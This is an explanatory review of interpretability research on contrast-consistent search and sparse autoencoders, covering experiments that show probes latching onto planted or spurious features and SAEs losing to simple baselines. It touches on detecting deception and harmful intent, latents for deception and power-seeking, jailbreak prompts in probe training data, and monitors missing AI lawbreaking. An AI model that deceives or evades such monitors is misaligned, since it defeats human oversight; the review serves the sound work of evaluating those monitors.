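This classifier's answer depends only on the inserted word, but the probe also has to detect which label the text contains. A probe that gave 1 to any text ending in "Shed" would give 1 to both halves of the pair, for a loss of 1 + 1 = 2. A zero-loss probe therefore needs a combined feature that is high for "positive" with "Shed" and for "negative" with "Banana", and low otherwise. Normalization doesn't remove this feature, because half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" texts have it, so subtracting each group's average shifts both groups equally.

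The second theorem extends the result to probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. For any trained probe and any set of answers, there is another probe with an identical loss that gives those answers. To construct it, one replaces p with 1 − p in both halves of every pair where the original probe's answer differs from the desired one. If the probe gave 0.9 and 0.2, the new one gives 0.1 and 0.8, which are just as consistent. (Farquhar and colleagues used a corrected confidence term for this proof, since the original rewards values near 0 but not values near 1.)

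Both theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express a given rule, and even if it can, training may not find it. But with a single prompt, Burns and colleagues had at most 600 training questions per dataset, while a GPT-J activation has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can fit almost any set of answers to those questions. The answers it learns then depend on what is easiest to find in the activations, which could be truth, though the loss gives no reason to expect that.

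### Random words and the opinions of Alice

Farquhar and colleagues planted competing features in the data to find out what CCS learns in practice. They used three language models, the largest of which was the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In each setting, they trained CCS 50 times from different random starting values. They also ran two standard unsupervised methods for comparison: principal component analysis (PCA), as in Burns and colleagues' third method, and k-means clustering.

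The first experiment added the words "Banana" and "Shed" to film reviews. On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50%, or chance, when the words were added. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. The results varied with the model and dataset. On a topic-classification task, CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the added word, and a model with extra training to follow instructions was less affected by the added words.

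Text in real datasets rarely ends in "Banana", so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla, but Farquhar and colleagues needed about five for the model trained to follow instructions, and CCS still found the right answer in some runs.

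In a third experiment, the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice identified the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not state her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla reproduced her errors on companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers, and so did all the methods on the instruction-following model.

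Farquhar and colleagues warned that the probe in the Alice experiments may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the label at the end of the text. This would be a simpler explanation than CCS finding the beliefs of whichever character is most prominent. They also looked for CCS probes that reflected the mistaken beliefs of political groups and found only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Their experiments establish that CCS can miss the truth when something else stands out more, which undermines the claim that it finds what a model knows. They don't show how often this would happen in unaltered data.

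The fourth experiment gives some evidence of how the methods behave when nothing is planted. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the instructions for a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid myths made all three methods more accurate, with the largest gains for PCA and k-means. A researcher without labels would not know which prompt to prefer. CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, which supports Emmons's argument that the consistency loss contributes little.

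Five of the six team members thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help anyone carry out a strategy for aligning AI systems, and 70% likely that the same was true of the broader family of unsupervised methods based on consistency. They had begun as enthusiasts and had tried to build a deception detector with CCS. They also named results that would change their minds, including a loss whose structure gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge.

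### From claim to test in a year

Burns and colleagues introduced CCS and made their claim about knowledge in the same paper, so all the lags start in December 2022.

| Event | Date | Months after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| First doubt (Huben) | December 2022 | Less than 1 |
| First critical experiments (Roger) | March 2023 | 3 |
| First critical paper (Levinstein and Herrmann) | Mid-2023 | About 7 |
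| Direct test with planted features (Farquhar and colleagues) | December 2023 | 12 |

The 12-month figure best fits the claim that consistency singles out knowledge, because Farquhar and colleagues were the first of these critics to test whether CCS would find the right answer or a known competing feature. A stricter critic could use 7 months instead, since Levinstein and Herrmann had by then reported probes unrelated to truth. The narrower hope that CCS finds one of only a few truth-like directions was tested after 3 months.

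Researchers continued to develop CCS. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different loss that seemed to give somewhat higher accuracy. Three years after the original paper, Schouten and Bloem (2025) restated CCS as an eigenvalue problem, which a computer can solve directly instead of by repeated training, and obtained similar accuracy. Both papers make CCS easier to understand or improve, but neither answers the objection that many features can satisfy a consistency loss.

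### Unsupervised elicitation after CCS

Despite the criticism, Farquhar and colleagues thought that contrast pairs might remain useful for interpretability, and simple methods such as PCA still recovered many correct answers from them when the data was unaltered. The field lacked a setting in which researchers could score a method against knowledge that a model has but does not report. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), released the same month as the test with Alice, provided 12 datasets for this purpose.

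Later methods also moved away from probes. One is internal coherence maximization, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. It searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the language model can predict from one another. When the training set is small, a model trained on those labels can match one trained on the correct labels. These conditions are much stricter than agreement between a statement and its negation, but the beliefs of a character or a political party could also meet them.

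In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues, including Roger, tested whether newer methods had overcome the problems found in CCS. They compared prompting methods, CCS, PCA and probes trained on an easy labelled task, using models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In place of internal coherence maximization, they used a method that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples. The two methods had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work.

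The first challenge was a feature more prominent than truth. The methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. In a harder case, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. The predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

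The second challenge was unbalanced training data. CCS and PCA got much worse at judging mathematical solutions when every solution in the training set was correct, as Angsten and Hays's work would suggest. When every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising. On computer commands, the task was to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on sequences of which at least 99% were safe. The score is the probability of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so chance is 0.5. The only probe to exceed 0.75 was trained on the easy labelled task instead of the unbalanced data. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

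For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no agreed right answer. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and uncertain scores to the opinions. They measured the share of the spread in a method's scores that came from the mathematics, with 50% meaning equal confidence in both. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some ranked the mathematical solutions well.

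Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes and adding the easy labelled task to the CCS loss. Each helped in some settings, but neither worked reliably. Some of the datasets are artificial, as they acknowledge, and they left out methods that retrain the whole model. Their results still matter for anyone who would use such a method to detect, for example, an AI system breaking the law in ways that people overlook. There would be no right answers to check the probe against, so a probe that had learned the wrong feature could keep making confident predictions without anyone noticing.

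## What was claimed for sparse autoencoder features in 2023 and 2024

Like CCS, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, but it learns thousands or millions of directions in a model's activations instead of one, and researchers work out afterwards what each represents. In autumn 2023, two teams reported that these directions were much easier to understand than individual neurons. By June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs on two of their commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The first critical tests also appeared in 2024, on much smaller models.

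### More concepts than neurons

A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its output is one number in an activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes networks hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a high output could indicate any of these.

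The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. A model that needs more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept its own direction, made up of many neurons, and let the directions overlap slightly. In two dimensions only two directions can be perpendicular, but three fit at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only concept 1 is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and dropping the negative values leaves concept 1 at full strength. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts show up at only half strength. This interference does little harm if concepts rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small artificial networks learn such arrangements when the concepts in their data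 are rare enough.

### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Its encoder gives each latent i a strength, and its decoder rebuilds the activation x as a weighted sum of the latents' directions:

f_i = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Each direction d_i has length one. Training adjusts all the weights, biases and directions to minimise a loss averaged over millions or billions of activations:

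L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between them.

The penalty is necessary because an SAE usually has more latents than the activation has numbers, so many different sums give the same result. In the example above, the three directions add up to zero, so (1, 0) equals both 1·d₁ and 2·d₁ + 1·d₂ + 1·d₃. Both sums rebuild the activation exactly, but their strengths total 1 and 4. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.1 and 0.4, so training favours the first. The method therefore assumes that the sparsest description is also the one that matches the model's own concepts.

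### Two papers in autumn 2023

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They scored the latents with an automatic procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 read five passages that strongly activated a latent and wrote a description of that latent. GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activation on ten other passages, half of them strongly activating and half random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

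On average, latents scored far higher than neurons, random directions or principal components in the early layers. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last. Individual scores were modest, with the first five latents in one dictionary scoring 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents affect what the model writes. They took sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and patched latents to make the model's prediction match the one for a sentence with a different name. Patching latents required fewer changes than patching principal components. They concluded that it is "possible to resolve superposition in language models" with a method that can be scaled up.

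On 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, mainly using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they held the latent at its maximum, the model produced Arabic script. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting values, had a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

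To judge more typical latents, a member of the team scored samples of activating text without knowing whether they came from latents or neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. As a control, the team also inspected, but did not score, latents from the same transformer with its weights shuffled. Many of these latents responded to single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the rest.

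The paper included a replication by Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, who found that a significant fraction of latents in another one-layer model were interpretable. But more than half of the latents were very rarely active, and nearly all of these shared an encoder direction that Nanda could not interpret.

Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary for general readers, described the latents as better units of analysis than neurons. The evidence supports this for ease of interpretation, but neurons were a weak baseline, with a median interpretability score of 0.

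### Claude, GPT-4 and the Golden Gate Bridge

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, published by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues on 21 May 2024, reported SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The best-known latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Nearly all of the latent's strongest activations were on references to the bridge. When the team held its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

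Raising a latent for programming errors made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model ignore a real error. When asked to forget a word, the model replied that it had. Raising a latent for inner conflict made it reveal the word and state that it could not forget. The team also found latents related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons.

These interventions are stronger evidence than a list of matching texts, because they show that a direction can change the output as its label predicts. But the bridge demonstration set the latent to ten times its normal maximum, well outside the model's ordinary range, so it gives little evidence of how much the model relies on that latent in everyday use.

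In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues described an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a simpler rule that keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. They also changed the SAE's starting weights and training loss, which left fewer latents unused. Only 7% never became active, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's largest SAE. In August, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for the open model Gemma 2, which let other researchers test SAEs without training their own.

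### What counted as evidence

All these papers measured reconstruction, but the result depends heavily on the comparison. Deleting a layer's activations makes a model worse at predicting text, and a common score is the share of that damage avoided by substituting the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues mainly studied scored 79%. Gao and colleagues got 98.2% for GPT-4, but they pointed out that deleting the activations does so much damage that even a poor SAE scores well. With the same SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

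Sparsity is easier to measure. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token. However, good reconstruction and high sparsity do not guarantee meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues noted that an SAE of unlimited size could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, but the latents would not explain anything.

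Scoring automatic descriptions tests meaning more directly, but it can favor descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high score even though it wrongly predicts activity on every other use of the word. The problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

The most memorable evidence came from selected examples. Bricken and colleagues said they chose theirs because they were easy to analyze, and Templeton and colleagues said theirs were not representative. Both teams also found that randomly chosen latents did better than neurons.

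### Hedges and headlines

The scaling papers acknowledged how little these measures could show. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no "ground truth" objective and that it was unclear whether their training loss captured what they cared about. Claude could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of them. They thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding them all with existing methods would take more computing power than had been used to train the model. They also warned that finding a latent for lying does not show that a model lies. Gao and colleagues reported that many randomly sampled activations still did not fit a single clear meaning, and called for research into which measures predict practical usefulness.

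Templeton and colleagues made one comparison with a simpler method. In a few case studies, they built probe directions from the same few examples they had used to find a latent. They could not interpret the probe directions, and in most cases could not steer the model with them. They cautioned that probes might do better with more data and that the practical advantage of SAEs "remains to be seen".

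Some readers described the results less carefully. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post about the paper that Anthropic had extracted "millions of understandable features". The largest SAE had about 12 million active latents, but nobody had checked that millions of them were understandable. A United Nations University blog post, *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, described the research as a step toward more trustworthy AI.

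### The first cautions

Robert Huben, who co-authored the September 2023 paper and had been among the first to question CCS, also gave an early warning about SAEs. In early 2024, Huben looked for latents in a model trained on the board game Othello, where results can be checked against the known state of the board. According to the title of the report, which Templeton and colleagues cite, SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features.

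*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, May 2024) appeared eight months after the first of the two founding papers. It tested whether latents could control which name a model writes in sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, and compared them with a dictionary built for this task using labels. The SAEs contained interpretable latents, but these controlled the text less well than the labelled dictionary did. SAEs trained on the task itself sometimes missed a relevant concept when a stronger one overshadowed it, or split a simple two-way distinction among many latents.

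In September 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger observed in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* that researchers had put more effort into scaling SAEs than into evaluating them. They tested whether latents separate two related facts, a city's country and its continent. If the "country" latents for Toronto are given the values they have for Tokyo, the model should place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. For each SAE, they trained a mask to choose which latents to swap, and did the same with neurons. The score averages how often the country changes as intended and how often the continent stays the same, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 50%.

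| Units swapped to change the country | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71% | 73% |
| SAE from Gao and colleagues | 73% | 70% |
| SAE from Joseph Bloom | 43% | 64% |
| First SAE from Apollo Research | 54% | 44% |
| Second SAE from Apollo Research | 59% | 44% |
| Directions trained with labels for this task | 94% | 94% |

Only one of the four SAEs roughly matched neurons, and all four did much worse than the labelled directions. The test covered 40 cities and a small, old model. The labelled directions were trained on the task, which gave them an advantage, but this does not explain why the other three SAEs did worse than neurons, which were selected by the same process as the latents. The result qualifies the 2023 claim by showing that latents can be easier to read than neurons without being better at separating the facts a model uses.

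*A is for Absorption* (2024), also from September, identified a problem with the labels and named it feature absorption. A latent may seem to activate on every word beginning with L but fail to activate on some of them because a more specific latent activates instead.

The sparsity penalty can encourage latents that miss some examples of the feature they usually detect. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for "begins with L" and one for "lion". Two separate latents would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single "lion" latent pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a strength of 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training can favour a "begins with L" latent that is inactive on "lion".

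In tests on Gemma Scope, absorption was more common in larger or sparser SAEs, although researchers had often treated greater size and sparsity as improvements. Earlier checks were poorly suited to catching it. Templeton and colleagues had measured whether a concept was present when its latent was active, but reported difficulty measuring whether the latent was active whenever the concept was present. Anyone using a "deception" latent to monitor a model would need to know whether it activates whenever deception is present.

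## Sparse autoencoders tested on practical tasks in 2025

Nobody has a full list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one. Early in 2025, three teams instead tested SAEs on downstream tasks, which can be defined and scored without reference to interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. If SAE latents match the concepts a model works with, they should help with at least some of these tasks. In each study, a simpler method did better than the SAEs.

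### Steering and detection in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) released *AxBench* in January 2025 to compare SAEs with about ten other methods on two tasks. In concept detection, the task is to judge whether a text contains a given concept, usually from a model's activations. In steering, the task is to make the model include the concept in its answers, often by adding a direction to the activations.

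The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, with 500 for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Every concept therefore had a latent that was supposed to represent it, which should have helped the SAEs. GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept, and the Gemma models wrote ordinary answers without it. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some test examples were meant to mislead detectors by using a related word in a different sense, such as a text about a savings bank when the concept was river banks.

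The score for detection was the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For steering, the model answered everyday instructions, and another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

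3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. A model that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge when someone asks for a recipe therefore scores nothing. Adding too little of a direction has no effect and adding too much ruins the answer, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best on five instructions and scored it on five others.

The table gives averages over the four layers. "Difference in means" is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains one direction for both tasks at once.

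| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning (best of three versions) | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

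Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from the automatic labels for their latents, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a latent instead, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, and they accept that the labels explain part of the poor result. But choosing a latent this way requires labelled examples, and a difference in means produces a better detector from the same examples with one subtraction. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, did about as well as the chosen latents, so many of the texts probably contained words that identified their concepts.

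Choosing latents with the training examples did not improve steering, so bad labels do not explain the steering result in the same way. Prompting scored 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE score stayed at about 0.17. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so prompting can be expected to work well. Difference in means is a closer comparison because it also adds a single direction to the activations. Its win rate against the SAEs was a modest 58.7%. The SAEs steered better than linear probes, although the probes were among the best detectors. For steering, the paper's subtitle, "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", is therefore true of only some simple baselines.

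### Probes on 113 datasets

In February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAEs on a common research task, training probes (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*). They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. Ordinary probes used Gemma-2-9B's whole activation at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

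An SAE loses some of the information in an activation, so Kantamneni and colleagues expected ordinary probes to win when good data was plentiful. With poor data, they thought, a small set of meaningful latents might have the advantage, since it gives a probe fewer ways to memorize accidents. They therefore tried four difficult conditions:

- scarce data, with as few as two training examples;
- class imbalance, with "yes" making up anything from 5% to 95% of the examples;
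- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped;
- shifted data, with test texts that differed from the training texts, for example in language.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured what SAE probes would add for a researcher who already has five standard methods, including logistic regression, the usual linear probe. Such a researcher would compare the methods on validation data, which is set aside for making choices, and use the one that scored best. They recorded that method's score on separate test data, then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. If the best standard method scored 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scored 0.91 and 0.87, the researcher would pick the SAE probe and get a test score 0.02 lower.

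With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes did not improve the average score at any setting. Validation scores were unreliable under label noise and shifted data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. The SAE probe had no average advantage with noisy labels, and it often did worse on the eight shifted datasets.

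One of these failures can be traced to a latent labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms. It picked out English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet had responded to several languages, but a reader could not tell from the living-room label that this latent would not. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank latents by relevance so that they could drop those that seemed to reflect quirks of the training data. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the drop therefore came from relevant latents that stopped working on the shifted data.

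There was little sign that better SAEs would change these results. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### How an early advantage disappeared

A few months earlier, the two lead authors, Kantamneni and Engels, had published a more favourable post on the same project. They later explained in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* why their results became "substantially more negative". They write that they had really wanted SAEs to win, but that several promising results faded once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

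The apparent advantage with noisy data came from choosing the best method by its test score. With this approach, adding another method can never lower the best score and may raise it by luck. In the example above, the researcher would have kept the standard method and its 0.89. When Kantamneni and Engels chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell in advance when the SAE probe would do better.

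Another advantage came from using the whole text instead of only its last token. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, had reported preliminary experiments at Anthropic on detecting harmful questions about biological weapons. They took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text (max-pooling). Their SAE classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 on questions translated into other languages or written in code, compared with 0.90 for a classifier trained on raw activations, but the raw-activation classifier did slightly better on questions written by people.

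Kantamneni and colleagues did not have the data to rerun this experiment, so they tried max-pooling on 60 of their own datasets. The share of cases in which SAE probes beat the last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But max-pooling suits latents, each of which is supposed to represent one concept, much better than it suits the individual numbers in a raw activation. When they added a fairer baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had already suggested that this kind of pooling might help both types of classifier.

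The same gap makes a later result from OpenAI hard to interpret. In April 2025, Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* found that max-pooled SAE probes on GPT-4o generally beat last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence and false answers. Max-pooling the raw activations did not help, but they did not test a probe that learns which tokens to weight. Some of the SAE probes' advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens. When the test texts differed from the training texts, the SAE probes generalized worse than ordinary probes in two of four cases. Tillman and Mossing got their most data-efficient results without an SAE, by asking the model about the text and then probing its activations.

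A reader objected under Kantamneni and Engels's post that even an ideal SAE might lose to ordinary probes on their 113 datasets. The study used one layer for every task, and the model might not represent the relevant concept at that layer. Other tasks might need more concepts than a probe with 16 latents can use, while an ordinary probe can combine any number of weak clues. The objection is a good reason not to treat the study as a measure of how well SAEs recover a model's concepts, but it does not help a researcher who needs a probe that works. Kantamneni and colleagues described probing as only a proxy for the usefulness of SAEs.

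### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* on 26 March 2025. The company's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs, and in an earlier progress update it had named scaling them and doing basic research on them as its two main goals. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the new study and the previous one, so the two were not fully independent.

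They trained probes to recognise when a user wants the model to help with something harmful. The data mixed harmful and harmless requests from several collections. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 of the same kind for validation. Another 3,850 examples were out-of-distribution, meaning they came from different sources and used jailbreaks absent from the training data.

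A dense probe, which can use every number in the activation, was almost perfect at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they did nearly perfectly on the validation data, but they were distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

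The researchers first checked whether they had used the wrong SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text rather than the model's own conversations, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in chat. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs from scratch on conversations worked no better.

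They also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes can use all the information the SAE keeps, so any loss in performance comes from what the SAE discards, not from the limit on the number of latents. The table shows how far their AUC fell below that of probes trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Training data | Test data of the same kind | Out-of-distribution data |
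|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstructions were nearly as good as the real activations on familiar data but scored 4 to 5 points lower on unfamiliar data. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data.

One weakness of the experiment is that the SAE probes could not have shown an advantage over a dense probe with an AUC of 0.999. Smith and colleagues did not know in advance that the dense probe would score so high, and they had said that coming close to the baseline in a different way would also count in the SAEs' favour. The result is therefore fair evidence that these SAEs fell short on this task. It does not show whether sparse probes would help on a task where dense probes struggle, although Kantamneni and colleagues' results on shifted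 datasets give little reason to expect that they would.

### Why fewer latents did not generalize better

The case for a sparse probe starts from the three kinds of pattern a probe can learn from its training data. The true signal holds everywhere, spurious correlations hold throughout the original data but not elsewhere, and noise occurs only in the training examples. With thousands of examples, neither kind of probe had much trouble ignoring the noise.

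Smith and colleagues found a spurious correlation in an early version of their data. The harmful requests were all instructions, and all the questions were in the harmless set. A probe that looked for question marks would have done well on both the training and the validation data but failed on a harmful question. A dense probe can detect such a clue by combining thousands of numbers. Smith and colleagues expected harmful intent to be a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small group of latents. If so, a probe limited to a few latents would pick those and have little capacity left for quirks of the data.

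Smith and colleagues list several ways this reasoning could fail. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, perhaps because it depends on the judgment of whoever labelled the data. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly, as in the living-room example, or may lack some of them. The spurious patterns may also have their own latents, in which case limiting the number of latents would not make a probe more likely to use the true signal.

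The last of these can certainly happen, because Smith and colleagues discovered the problem with the questions when they found that a latent for question marks was among the best at separating the two sets. The reconstruction test also supports the idea that the SAEs were missing something. The team guessed that there was a mixture of causes. If the SAEs are at fault, better training might fix them, but if harmful intent is not among the model's basic concepts, even a perfect SAE would not have a latent for it.

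In an exchange under the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that a probe on a perfect SAE might still generalize no better than a dense one. In his view, the experiment tested a claim about classification, that classifiers improve when they rely on few concepts, rather than a claim about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for instance by removing irrelevant ones. A member of the DeepMind team replied that an SAE ought to help with harmful intent if its purpose is practical, and that such a large gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts. Marks is right about the logic, since the test combined a claim about SAEs with a claim about sparse classifiers. But one practical reason for having SAEs was the hope that sparse probes would generalize better, and in this experiment they did not.

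### What the DeepMind team decided

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic SAE research, at least for a time, and turned to other topics, such as comparing models and studying models trained to deceive. They wrote that their own probing results were disheartening but would not have justified the change alone. They also cited *AxBench*, the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, a negative result on making models unlearn dangerous knowledge, and known defects such as feature absorption. They were most worried by how few clear successes there were. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing tasks on which SAEs beat the baselines.

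They did not conclude that SAEs are useless or that all work on them should stop. They could not tell which flaws were fundamental and which could be fixed, and they did not extend their result to all out-of-distribution tasks. They kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring puzzling model behaviour, and suggested that future research focus on the method's limits rather than on improving reconstruction. They also speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, a judgment about how to spend research time that goes beyond what the three experiments could show.

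### Finding what nobody thought to look for

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues in one way, by exposing the problem with the questions. They doubted they would have noticed it using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data by hand. They then cleaned the data, which also removed a flaw that could have misled the dense probe, so the final comparison understates the SAE's contribution.

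Other teams had similar experiences. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found a latent for instructions about academic formatting that their classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness. When they added such instructions to harmful questions, classifiers with and without an SAE misclassified the questions as harmless. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for punctuation could separate human from ChatGPT texts in one dataset with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

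They also looked at CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The activations of a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels, and many of the sentences in question did look ungrammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority classification differed from 25% of the labels. Human judges in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13%, so the models may have been too strict, but both figures suggest a real problem with the labels.

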